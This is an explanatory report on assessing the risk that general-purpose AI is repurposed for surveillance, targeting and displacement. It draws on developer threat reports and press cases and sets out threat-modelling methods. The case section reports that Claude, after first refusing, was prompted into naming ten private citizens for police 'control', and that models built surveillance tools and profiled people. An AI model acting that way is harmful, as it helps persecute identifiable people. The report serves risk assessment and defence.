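# How developers assess the risk that general-purpose AI is repurposed for surveillance, targeting or forced displacement

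## What repurposing means and what an assessment has to answer

General-purpose AI models can transcribe speech and translate, search and summarise text. Their developers sell these functions, directly or through cloud companies, to retailers, hospitals, police forces and armies. Much of the risk arises because the same function can serve very different purposes.

A speech-recognition model can be repurposed for surveillance without any change to the model. A call centre can use one to transcribe recordings of its customers, then search the text for complaints. An agency that intercepts phone calls can do the same to a whole population, so an analyst who could once listen to only a small sample can now search all of it for a name or a street. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, described such a programme.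 An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, and that analysts could cross-check the results with the military's own targeting systems. The call centre and the interception programme differ in whose speech is transcribed, whether the speakers agreed to be recorded, and what happens to someone whose words match a search.

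Repurposing also changes how much harm an error can do. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model Whisper can produce text that nobody spoke. In a call centre, such an error can garble a complaint. One Israeli officer told the AP reporters that faulty machine translation of Arabic into Hebrew had led to targeting errors he had witnessed, although the military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check such translations.

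### The terms

*General-purpose AI* means a model, or a service built on one, that can do many kinds of tasks and was not built for a single use. Much of the literature calls such models foundation models. *Repurposing* means using a product for something its provider neither designed nor sold it for. Both new users and existing customers can do this.

*Mass surveillance* is collecting or analysing information about many people without individual grounds for suspicion, though definitions vary across contracts and laws. *Targeting* is selecting particular people or places for attack, arrest, detention or other coercive action, which is broader than the military sense of the word. *Forced displacement* is making people leave their homes by force, threat or official order, and includes both deportation and transfer within a territory. These three harmful uses often occur together, because an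 authority that wants to remove a group first needs to know who belongs to it and where they live. The definitions used here apply whether or not the conduct is legal. Even if a court has approved the surveillance or a statute authorises the deportation, an assessor still has to describe what the product did before anyone can argue about whether it was lawful.

Military systems can be mistaken for general-purpose AI. Lavender and Gospel are Israeli military systems that help to select targets. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) states plainly that Lavender is not a foundation model, but Defense One's article on that paper, *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, described it as one. An army that builds its own targeting system has not repurposed anything, but a developer's responsibility comes into question when its product supplies information to such a system,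 for instance by translating calls that the system then uses.

### What the provider controls and sees

How much a company can do about repurposing depends on the form in which it supplies the product.

| Layer | What the provider controls | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Training before release, and the licence | Almost nothing once a user has copied the file |
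| Hosted model | Who gets an account, what the model refuses, whether access continues | Requests and answers, if the provider keeps logs and the contract lets it read them |
| Cloud storage and computing | Who may rent capacity, and on what terms | Contracts, invoices, support messages and usage totals, but ordinarily not the stored content |
| Finished application | What the software does, and which customers get which functions | The intended purpose and often the customer's set-up; the data only if the vendor also runs the service |

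A developer that publishes a model's weights has to finish its assessment beforehand, because this kind of release is the hardest to correct later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* warns that open models also increase the damage that terrorist groups and militias can do. Developers can't screen out those users by vetting customers.

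Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's servers, but the company that trained the model may not be the one that holds the customer's account. Mednick and colleagues found that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it had no partnership with that military. Government customers may also run models in environments that the developer cannot monitor. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments.

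A storage provider can know the size of an archive without knowing what is in it. Internal Microsoft data that AP reporters reviewed showed the Israeli military's stored data doubling to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, but that figure gives little basis for inferring what the storage was for. It took a press investigation, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, to establish publicly that a military intelligence unit was keeping audio files of millions of Palestinians' calls on Azure.

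The vendor of a finished application usually knows the most about its purpose, and is often not the company that trained the model. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor that Khlaaf and colleagues cite, advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from publicly available intelligence. A customer who uses it to write those reports is using it as sold. If the platform runs on a general-purpose model, the repurposing happened when the vendor built on that model, and the model's developer may see only a busy business account. An assessor who examines only the application or only the model could conclude in good faith that no repurposing took place.

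### Three kinds of misuser

The word "misuse" tends to suggest an outsider who breaks the provider's terms, such as someone who opens an account under a false description or strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a case in which someone took web addresses from a commercial face-recognition service and used a foundation model to infer strangers' names, jobs and other personal details. Outsiders are the easiest misusers to think about because the provider has no stake in keeping them and, on a hosted service, can close their accounts.

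A customer who drifts from the agreed use is harder to spot because the account is genuine. Suppose a ministry buys transcription for a public helpline and two years later feeds it intercepted calls. No new sale takes place, so the provider has no occasion to ask questions. The only sign may be a change in volume, which is ambiguous. Mednick and colleagues found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level shortly before the October 2023 attack. A war could produce such a rise with or without a change in the kind of work.

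Providers also permit some government uses that critics consider abusive, and they have moved towards permitting more. The AP reports that OpenAI replaced its ban on military use in early 2024 with an allowance for national security work that fits its mission, and that Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance a year later. OpenAI now rules out support for mass *domestic* surveillance, meaning a government's surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction. It does not categorically exclude intelligence operations or offensive military operations, and it applies heightened scrutiny to systems that perform critical targeting functions instead of refusing them.

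A customer of this kind and its critics may agree about what it did and disagree about whether it was wrong. The Israeli military told the AP that its AI tools make intelligence work more accurate and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties, and the Belfer Center group finds it plausible that AI could reduce the misidentification of targets. Critics conclude the opposite from the death toll in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military but said it had found no evidence to date that they had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. An assessor who counts only breaches of the terms will miss the harm done by permitted uses. A service sold for intelligence work is not, strictly speaking, repurposed when an intelligence agency uses it, but the model inside it may be, if its developer trained and tested it for other work. The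 consequences for the people affected are the same either way.

### The dispute over priorities

Khlaaf and colleagues, two of them at the AI Now Institute and one at Signal, argued in October 2024 that the debate about dual-use models had focused on the wrong cases. Policymakers and developers worried that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, while militaries were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

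The paper finds the same neglect in policy. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no existing model passed the general threshold, so an army could use a commercial model for surveillance without triggering a report. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, so that example no longer applies, but the revocation doesn't answer the wider criticism. The paper also identifies personal data as the link between commerce and targeting. Developers train models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Attackers can extract some of it by querying the model, even without access to its weights, and no available technique reliably prevents this. The paper therefore suggests considering the removal of personal data from training sets,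 and perhaps keeping military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

The paper's complaint about neglect is better supported than its account of the mechanism. The deployed systems it describes, including Lavender and Gospel, are not foundation models, and most of its military examples that do involve foundation models are sales pitches and advertisements. Firmer evidence came four months later with the AP investigation, which Khlaaf herself described as the first confirmation that militaries were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. In that case, the personal data came from calls collected by the customer's own interception programme. A model trained on no personal data could have transcribed those calls just as well, so removing personal data from the training set would not have helped.

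Developers have a serious case for how they rank risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons fit these criteria well. They could cause enormous casualties, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for help with weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Developers also have a defined threshold to test for, since OpenAI's "High" level begins where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Such thresholds lead to decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier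 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its "Critical" cyber level for a coming model, a level that requires safeguards even during development.

Surveillance fits these criteria poorly, although it is clearly plausible. It may not be net new, since governments tapped phones long before 2021. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if the same actor could not previously have reached it at that scale or cost, and searching everyone's calls cheaply might qualify. Whether surveillance is severe enough depends on what it leads to. A campaign of killing could meet the threshold, but detaining a hundred thousand people without grave injury would not. The main obstacle is measurement. A test of transcription quality gives the same score for the call centre and the interception programme, and the model became good enough for both at the same time. The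 danger depends on who the user is and whose data they hold, which a capability threshold does not measure.

That is a good reason not to treat surveillance like a pathogen, but it isn't a reason to leave surveillance unassessed, as the current frameworks do. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and its list of areas for further research doesn't include surveillance either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but its categories also leave out surveillance. They are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal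 impacts. Google covers CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for significant but less than severe risks, though so far only for CBRN and for machine-learning research and misalignment.

The companies' rules of conduct do address the subject. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, listed "persecution or mass surveillance" among the harms that they should never facilitate. Such a rule matters, but it lacks the procedure OpenAI follows for a tracked category, which consists of a written account of how the harm would come about, tests against a threshold, and a report before release on whether the safeguards suffice.

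### The questions, in order

An assessment of repurposing has to supply that procedure without relying on a capability threshold. The first step is to specify who could do what to whom. "Misuse for surveillance" is too vague to test. A testable description is "An interior ministry with a helpline contract transcribes intercepted calls from one region to find protest organisers", because it identifies an actor, a task and the people at risk, and shows which layers of the product are involved.

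The next question is how much the product adds to what the ministry can already do. The ministry may already employ linguists or own older software, so the assessment should attribute to the product only the harm that the ministry could not have done without it, or not at the same scale. The answer depends on the first question, because a product that adds little to a large intelligence service may add a great deal to a municipal police force.

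Asking what would stop the repurposing is useful only after that. A model's refusals will do little to prevent it, because a request to transcribe an intercepted call can look like any other transcription request. Prevention depends mainly on the choice of customer, the contract and the power to cut off service. Whether the provider has any of these controls depends on the layer of the technology stack at which it sells.

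The last question is how anyone would find out that a model had been repurposed. If the provider sees only invoices and usage totals, it has to decide in advance which changes in them would prompt an inquiry and who could look further. If it sees nothing, as with downloaded weights, detection depends on journalists, researchers and the people under surveillance, who may never learn which product was involved.

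## Documented cases and the tasks the AI performed

A threat description is easier to write and defend when something similar has already happened. Past cases come from developers' threat reports, leaked documents, government registers and the press, which vary widely in how carefully they describe what the AI did. An assessor should record five things about each case: who the actor was and how well established that is, which product they used, what specific task the model performed, how the case came to light, and what remains unverified. The task needs the most care, because "used ChatGPT for surveillance" could mean that a model read a million messages or that it corrected the grammar in a brochure.

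### Operation Peer Review

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese business hours and seemed to type their prompts by hand. OpenAI banned the accounts and chose the operation's name because the operators promoted and reviewed surveillance tools.

The operators used ChatGPT for some tasks that people once did with a search engine, such as looking up American think tanks and Australian and Cambodian politicians. They also gave it screenshots of English-language documents to read, translate and analyse. Some showed announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Others appeared to concern diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific, and OpenAI could not tell whether they were authentic. The operators also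 generated short comments about Chinese dissident organisations, but OpenAI could not find the comments posted anywhere.

ChatGPT also wrote what read like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool meant to scan posts on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The operators had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Another account in the cluster used ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared to run the tool. The model mentioned most often in this code was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, running through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.

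OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its own models, and it could not tell whether the code had ever been run. The case file therefore needs separate entries for ChatGPT and Llama. OpenAI had the ChatGPT conversations, so it is well established that ChatGPT was used for marketing text, proofreading, translation, document analysis and debugging. For Llama, the only established fact is that its name appears in the code. The claims about embassies and agents come from promotional material, whose writers had an incentive to exaggerate.

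The tasks ChatGPT did may have been harmful. Debugging may have made a broken program work, and translating the announcement of a Uyghur protest is arguably a small act of monitoring. But if the tool worked, Llama did the bulk reading, and Meta had no account it could ban.

### Proposals, look-ups and status reports

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes users who also mostly asked ChatGPT for help with documents. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, who OpenAI judged was likely connected to a government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed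 as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the user never defined. The user did not ask ChatGPT to help build it. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any agency had used such a system, so the case is evidence only of an intention to track a group's movements.

Two other users asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It returned only public information, which answered neither question, so a case file should list such requests as attempts.

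Attributions tend to become more certain as people repeat them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributed the Uyghur proposal to "Chinese government entities", dropping the original "likely" without giving new evidence. Copying the attribution from the first detailed account is safer.

In the most informative case that OpenAI published in early 2026 (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns to harass and silence critics at home and abroad. ChatGPT itself did hardly any surveillance. The status reports described the use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly with open-weight models on local machines, and one named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but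 it could check some of the user's other claims against the public internet. A rare hashtag from one report had spread in small quantities on several platforms, and fake obituaries of a living dissident had circulated as described. These matches lend a little weight to the claims that OpenAI couldn't check.

Another group of users, likely in China, asked for the concept of a system to scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it, according to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026).

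The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance* reports Google's finding that a known Chinese hacking group used Gemini to compile information on specific people in Pakistan. Google disabled the group's assets and acknowledged that the group's campaign had included "similar targets" there. This suggests, but does not show, that the group attacked the people it had looked up.

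### Claude as engineer and analyst

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Anthropic's model Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It captures calls and texts, recognises a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had that component's warrant requirement removed.

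It is less clear whether Claude itself wrote any dossiers. Anthropic states in its overview that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers, but writes in the case description that the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers on any tasked phone number". Claude probably wrote the code and another model writes the dossiers, since the finished platform runs entirely on local models. The use of local models also explains why banning the account ended Claude's engineering work but left the platform running.

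A student at a Chinese police academy, whom Anthropic linked to a municipal cyber police unit, asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", under headings such as stopping petitioners, coercive questioning and close monitoring. What happened to them is unknown. Helping to select people in this way is targeting in the broad sense, and few public cases connect a model's output so directly to named people.

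In another operation, the operator extracted chatter in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups without using Claude, then had Claude turn it into profiles of people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The profiles included debts, disillusionment and relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived for the operator, who knew no Arabic. Claude declined requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

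The Iranian cases separate the model's two roles well. Two units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies shared a central case-management system but used Claude differently:

- One had Claude write tools, including a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social media users.
- The other had it build a web interface for the case system and analyse 155,216 tweets, work that ended in a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

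Claude refused explicit requests for profiling, but it complied with many requests for surveillance software, which can look like ordinary programming.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked the work to a surveillance vendor called S2T. Claude had sorted posts, about 25 at a time, by the author's location, demographic group and politics. A journalists' network had published details of a leaked S2T brochure in 2023, and they closely matched what Anthropic saw. The brochure also advertised later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups and hacking devices, but Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had carried these out against real targets before the ban.

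Press summaries omit such distinctions. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that "the Chinese government" used Claude to score the political sensitivity of social media posts and then pick people for control. Anthropic attributed the daily scoring of posts and news to an operator it judged, with medium confidence, to be a contractor, and the ten names to the police academy student.

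### Language models in military targeting software

Developers can describe in detail the targeting work of users they have banned. Anthropic found a China-based defence researcher building a suite of about 16 modules for electronic warfare and the suppression of air defences. Claude helped write software that ranks radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability and assigns jamming missions to them. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user, linked to Iran, had Claude compile handbooks for tracking US warships from public sources, including a roster of personnel taken from photo captions. There is no public evidence that armed forces acted on the results in either case.

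Much less is public about Claude's work for the US military. Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite, drone and other intelligence and helps staff find and prioritise targets. Its use in the 2026 war with Iran is confirmed. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, told the BBC that platforms like Maven had been "instrumental to the management of the conflict" and that responsibility stayed with the military, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, calling the war the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI systems let officers sift vast amounts of data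 in seconds, NDTV reported. Neither he nor the two executives mentioned Claude in these statements.

The evidence that Claude was used inside Maven comes from press reporting. Al-Monitor (2026) gives the most precise account of Claude's function, saying that it lets users query the system in ordinary language. It adds that the arrangement was ending because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's demand that its model not be used for fully automated strikes. The public dispute over the terms of use is strong evidence that the Pentagon had Claude, but it does not show what officers asked Claude to do or whether any answer changed the choice of a target.

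Many outlets repeat the claim, but they are not independent sources for it. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relies on The Guardian and The Washington Post, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the claim only to "reporting". Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were mistaken to see Claude as the main driver of American target selection. It says Maven was the more important system, but that even Maven is not best understood as an "AI targeting system".

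Some accounts of the US military's strikes on 1,000 targets attribute more to AI than the Washington Post's reporting does. The Post, as quoted by OODA Loop, wrote that the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that Maven was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritisation, according to three people familiar with the system. OODA Loop's own summary says the military used Maven, "integrated with Claude", to find and prioritise all 1,000. An incident database entry, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), says that Maven generated over 1,000 strike options and that its recommendations led to civilian deaths, including in the bombing of a school. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. The Post's anonymous sources support Maven's involvement in targeting, but they do not establish that Maven, let alone Claude, proposed the strike on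 the school.

The Israeli case that Mednick and colleagues reported is still the better evidence about a specific task, because Israeli officers described what the software did and mistakes that resulted.

### Locating and moving people

The best documented displacement case is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a Palantir tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, lists it in a public inventory of AI uses. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool's language model only extracts addresses from unstructured text in criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. Deportation officers then review the leads and decide which to act on.

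ELITE, the tool that uses the model, does much more than the model itself. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ICE uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living, and that the health department supplies some of the addresses. The report drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. In passages reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 404 Media describes a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address.

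These accounts suggest that the language model plays a small part. If DHS is right that it only extracts addresses, other software must draw the map and calculate the score, and no language model is needed for addresses the health department supplies in a structured database. The inventory entry doesn't include how many leads depend on an extracted address or how often the extraction is wrong. A misread address could still send officers to the wrong home.

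DHS first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact" and then decided that it was not. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the test, which is whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. DHS argues that it isn't, because the output is only normalised address data and officers validate it before they act. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* objects that ELITE directs enforcement towards whole neighbourhoods based on probabilities, which raises questions about warrants and probable cause. DHS's argument is reasonable for the address extractor, but it does little to show that a tool that helps decide where officers go is not high-impact.

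A second ICE system gives the model more room for judgement. Since May 2025, a language model has summarised tips that the public submits online and recommended a case category from a fixed list, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Analysts see the summary before they read the details, so a slanted summary could affect how they read an accusation. DHS classes this use, like the first, as not high-impact. For both systems, the inventory names Palantir as the vendor but describes the models only as "commercially available", so a developer can't tell from the entries whether its own model is used.

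The AI's role in the Israeli military's evacuation orders in Gaza is unknown. Mednick and colleagues documented uses of AI in intelligence and targeting, but they did not document a model choosing which areas to evacuate, or drafting or sending the orders. The orders count as forced displacement under the definition used here, so they belong in the file with the AI's task listed as "unknown". Listing it as "none" would require evidence that AI played no part. A military that can search intercepted calls could in principle use them to see who has stayed behind, but that is a hypothesis for a threat model and shouldn't appear in a list of cases.

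### The cases compared

| Case | What the general-purpose model did | How it came to light | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Review, likely China, 2025 | ChatGPT wrote pitches, analysed documents and debugged code; the code named Llama as the tool's model | Developer's investigation | Whether the tool ever ran |
| Uyghur travel warning, likely China, 2025 | ChatGPT helped to draft a proposal | Developer's investigation | Whether anyone built the system |
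| "Cyber special operations", China, 2025 | ChatGPT edited status reports | Developer's investigation | Monitoring and profiling on local models |
| Lakana 360, Mali, 2026 | Claude designed and wrote software | Developer's investigation | Who has been harmed; whether Claude wrote any dossiers |
| "Control" list, China, 2026 | Claude named ten people and suggested measures | Developer's investigation | Whether police acted on it |
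| Air-defence suppression suite, China, 2026 | Claude helped to write software that ranks targets | Developer's investigation | Any operational use |
| Maven, United States, 2026 | Claude reportedly answered queries in ordinary language | Press, partly from anonymous sources | Its influence on any strike |
| ELITE, United States, since 2025 | An unnamed model extracted addresses from records | Government inventory and leaked material | Error rate; share of leads affected |
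| ICE tip line, United States, since 2025 | An unnamed model summarised and sorted tips | Government inventory | Effect on analysts' decisions |
| Evacuation orders, Gaza | Unknown | No AI role established | Whether any model had a part |

Most of the cases in the table come from developers' investigations of their own accounts, and developers' threat reports cover users who break the rules. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so a police officer there who uses ChatGPT for any purpose is breaking its rules. An agency that buys the same model under a contract and complies with its terms will not appear in such a report, even if its use of the model harms people. The predominance of Chinese and Iranian cases is therefore poor evidence that those states use AI for surveillance more than others do.

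The developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical misuse, while OpenAI calls its October 2025 selection a "limited snapshot". Both can report only the misuse they notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A careful ministry could do most of its work through such requests, and the developer might not notice.

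Authorised use tends to become public late and in less detail. Observers had long believed that Palantir regularly supplied DHS, but FedScoop noted that the 2025 inventory was the first to mention the company. Journalists revealed that the Israeli military stored an archive of intercepted calls on Azure.

Models run locally leave the fewest traces. Investigators learned of the tool in Peer Review, the Chinese police's claimed monitoring systems and the platform in Mali only because someone also used ChatGPT or Claude for part of the work. If those users had done everything with downloaded models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

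## Building the threat model step by step

Past cases show what people have already done with general-purpose models, but an assessor also has to work out what a particular customer could do with a particular product, including things nobody has done yet. Assessors usually do this with a threat model, a written account of who could misuse the product, for what purpose, by which steps, and where someone could stop them. A good threat model is specific enough that a colleague can point to a single step and explain why it is wrong.

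### The procedure

A threat model starts with a description of the harm and the people who would suffer it, such as "families lose their homes because officials could find them." The assessor then has to ask how officials would find these families, and may discover that a good translation service would help them do it. An assessor who started from the translation service would mostly think of bad translations. The description should also cover people outside the targeted group, such as relatives at the same address or strangers with the same name.

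The assessor should next list the actors, starting with the customer who signed the contract. The list continues with other departments that can use the same account, contractors who connect the customer's systems, a later government that inherits those systems, and outsiders who might steal the data. For the customer, the assessor should write down harmful uses that the contract permits as well as those it forbids.

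The assessor then breaks the operation into stages. Five are enough for most of the known cases:

- Collecting: getting hold of calls, posts, case files or location records.
- Transcribing or translating: turning this material into text that an official can read and search.
- Linking identities: establishing that the voice on a call, the name in a file and the tenant at an address belong to the same person.
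- Ranking: choosing whom to deal with, and in what order.
- Acting: the arrest, strike, eviction or deportation.

Real operations do not always follow this order. For instance, an arrest can yield a phone full of new material, which returns the operation to the collection stage.

For each stage, the assessor marks whether the product does the work, helps someone build the tool that does it, or plays no part. Building the tool and running it need separate entries because they may involve different models, as with the surveillance platform in Mali.

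The last step is to record the assumptions the assessment depends on, the signs that an assumption no longer holds, and the points at which someone could intervene. "Officials can search only one case at a time" is a useful assumption because the vendor can build that limit into the software and check that it still works. "The ministry will use the service responsibly" is not a useful assumption, because nobody can say what observation would refute it. If the provider cannot check an assumption, the assessor should not use it to lower the risk rating.

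Several established methods from AI policy, software security and human rights work can help fill in these steps, but they differ a good deal in how well they handle misuse by authorized customers.

### Threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1

The nearest thing to an official American template is NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advises developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. The developer then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, allowing for the actor's motives, existing barriers and the tools the actor already has. The developer should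 also record why it thinks the list of profiles covers enough and how it will update the list.

The chain of tasks is the most useful part for assessing repurposing. The institute points out that harm often depends on a series of tasks, only some of which the model helps with. This is true of almost every case of surveillance and displacement described so far. One capability may also need several profiles. The institute gives the example of automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal gang and a state would use differently. By the same reasoning, a service that translates refugees' statements needs separate profiles for a thief who steals the statements and a ministry that holds them.

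It is less clear whether the guidelines cover surveillance. It is not among the scenarios in the main text, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, and sexual imagery of children or of non-consenting adults. The two appendices on particular fields cover chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. The definition is broader than these examples, since it includes models that could pose a serious risk to security or to public health or safety. The inclusion of sexual imagery also means that harm to individuals can count. A developer could therefore write a surveillance profile consistent with the guidelines, but nothing in them would prompt a developer to do so.

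The wording creates further gaps. The guidelines concern deliberate misuse by "malicious actors", a description that few vendors would apply to a government customer acting under a statute. They also cover "unauthorized use", in which someone with legitimate access breaks the terms of service. That includes a customer that drifts from the agreed purpose, but not one whose contract allows the harmful use. Accidental harm is out of scope, so a mistranslation that sends officers to the wrong home would not count. For cloud companies, the advice is mainly about protecting model weights from theft, which would not have stopped the archive of Palestinian calls from being stored on Azure. The advice to companies that build applications on someone else's model is more relevant, because in it the institute accepts that their choice of setting and use can change the risk.

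AI 800-1 has also stayed a draft. The comment period announced in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* ran until 15 March 2025, and three months later the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates for the centre still showed the second draft and no final version. The centre has since produced a draft on a related subject, measuring how much AI adds to an actor's abilities, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A developer can borrow AI 800-1's threat-profile structure, but a claim to "comply with AI 800-1" would mean little.

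### Attack trees, misuse cases and LINDDUN

Security engineers have drawn attack trees for decades. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the things needed to achieve it on branches below. The attacker needs every branch joined by AND, but only one of the branches joined by OR. If each branch has an estimated cost, branches joined by AND cost their sum, and branches joined by OR cost as much as the cheapest one. To stop the attack, a defender has to cut only one branch under an AND, but all of them under an OR.

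A simpler method is to write misuse cases. Software designers describe normal functions as "use cases", such as "a caseworker searches an applicant's file for relatives". A misuse case is the hostile counterpart, such as "an enforcement officer searches every file for members of one group". Beside it, the designer writes whatever would prevent it, such as limiting each search to one assigned case. Because the two sentences are so alike, the method helps show how little a product has to change before it becomes dangerous.

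Neither technique requires the attacker to be an outsider, but security teams tend to assume one. Microsoft's STRIDE, an early and widely used checklist, covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A ministry that logs in with its own password and searches its own files does none of these.

Privacy threat modelling is a closer fit for these risks. Its best-known framework, LINDDUN, comes from KU Leuven in Belgium, and Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* lists its seven types of threat. They are linking (connecting records about a person or group), identifying (learning who someone is), non-repudiation (leaving people unable to deny what they said or did), detecting (learning that a record exists without reading it), data disclosure, unawareness (people not knowing what happens to their data) and non-compliance.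 According to the same page, most companies think only of data disclosure and non-compliance. Linking and identifying matter more when the risk is forced displacement.

To apply LINDDUN, an analyst draws a diagram of how data moves between people, processes and stores, then checks each part against the seven threat types. Threat trees, which work much like attack trees, show the common ways each threat arises. The method's strength is its thoroughness, because a new data flow, such as one between a document archive and an address register, is hard to overlook once it is on the diagram.

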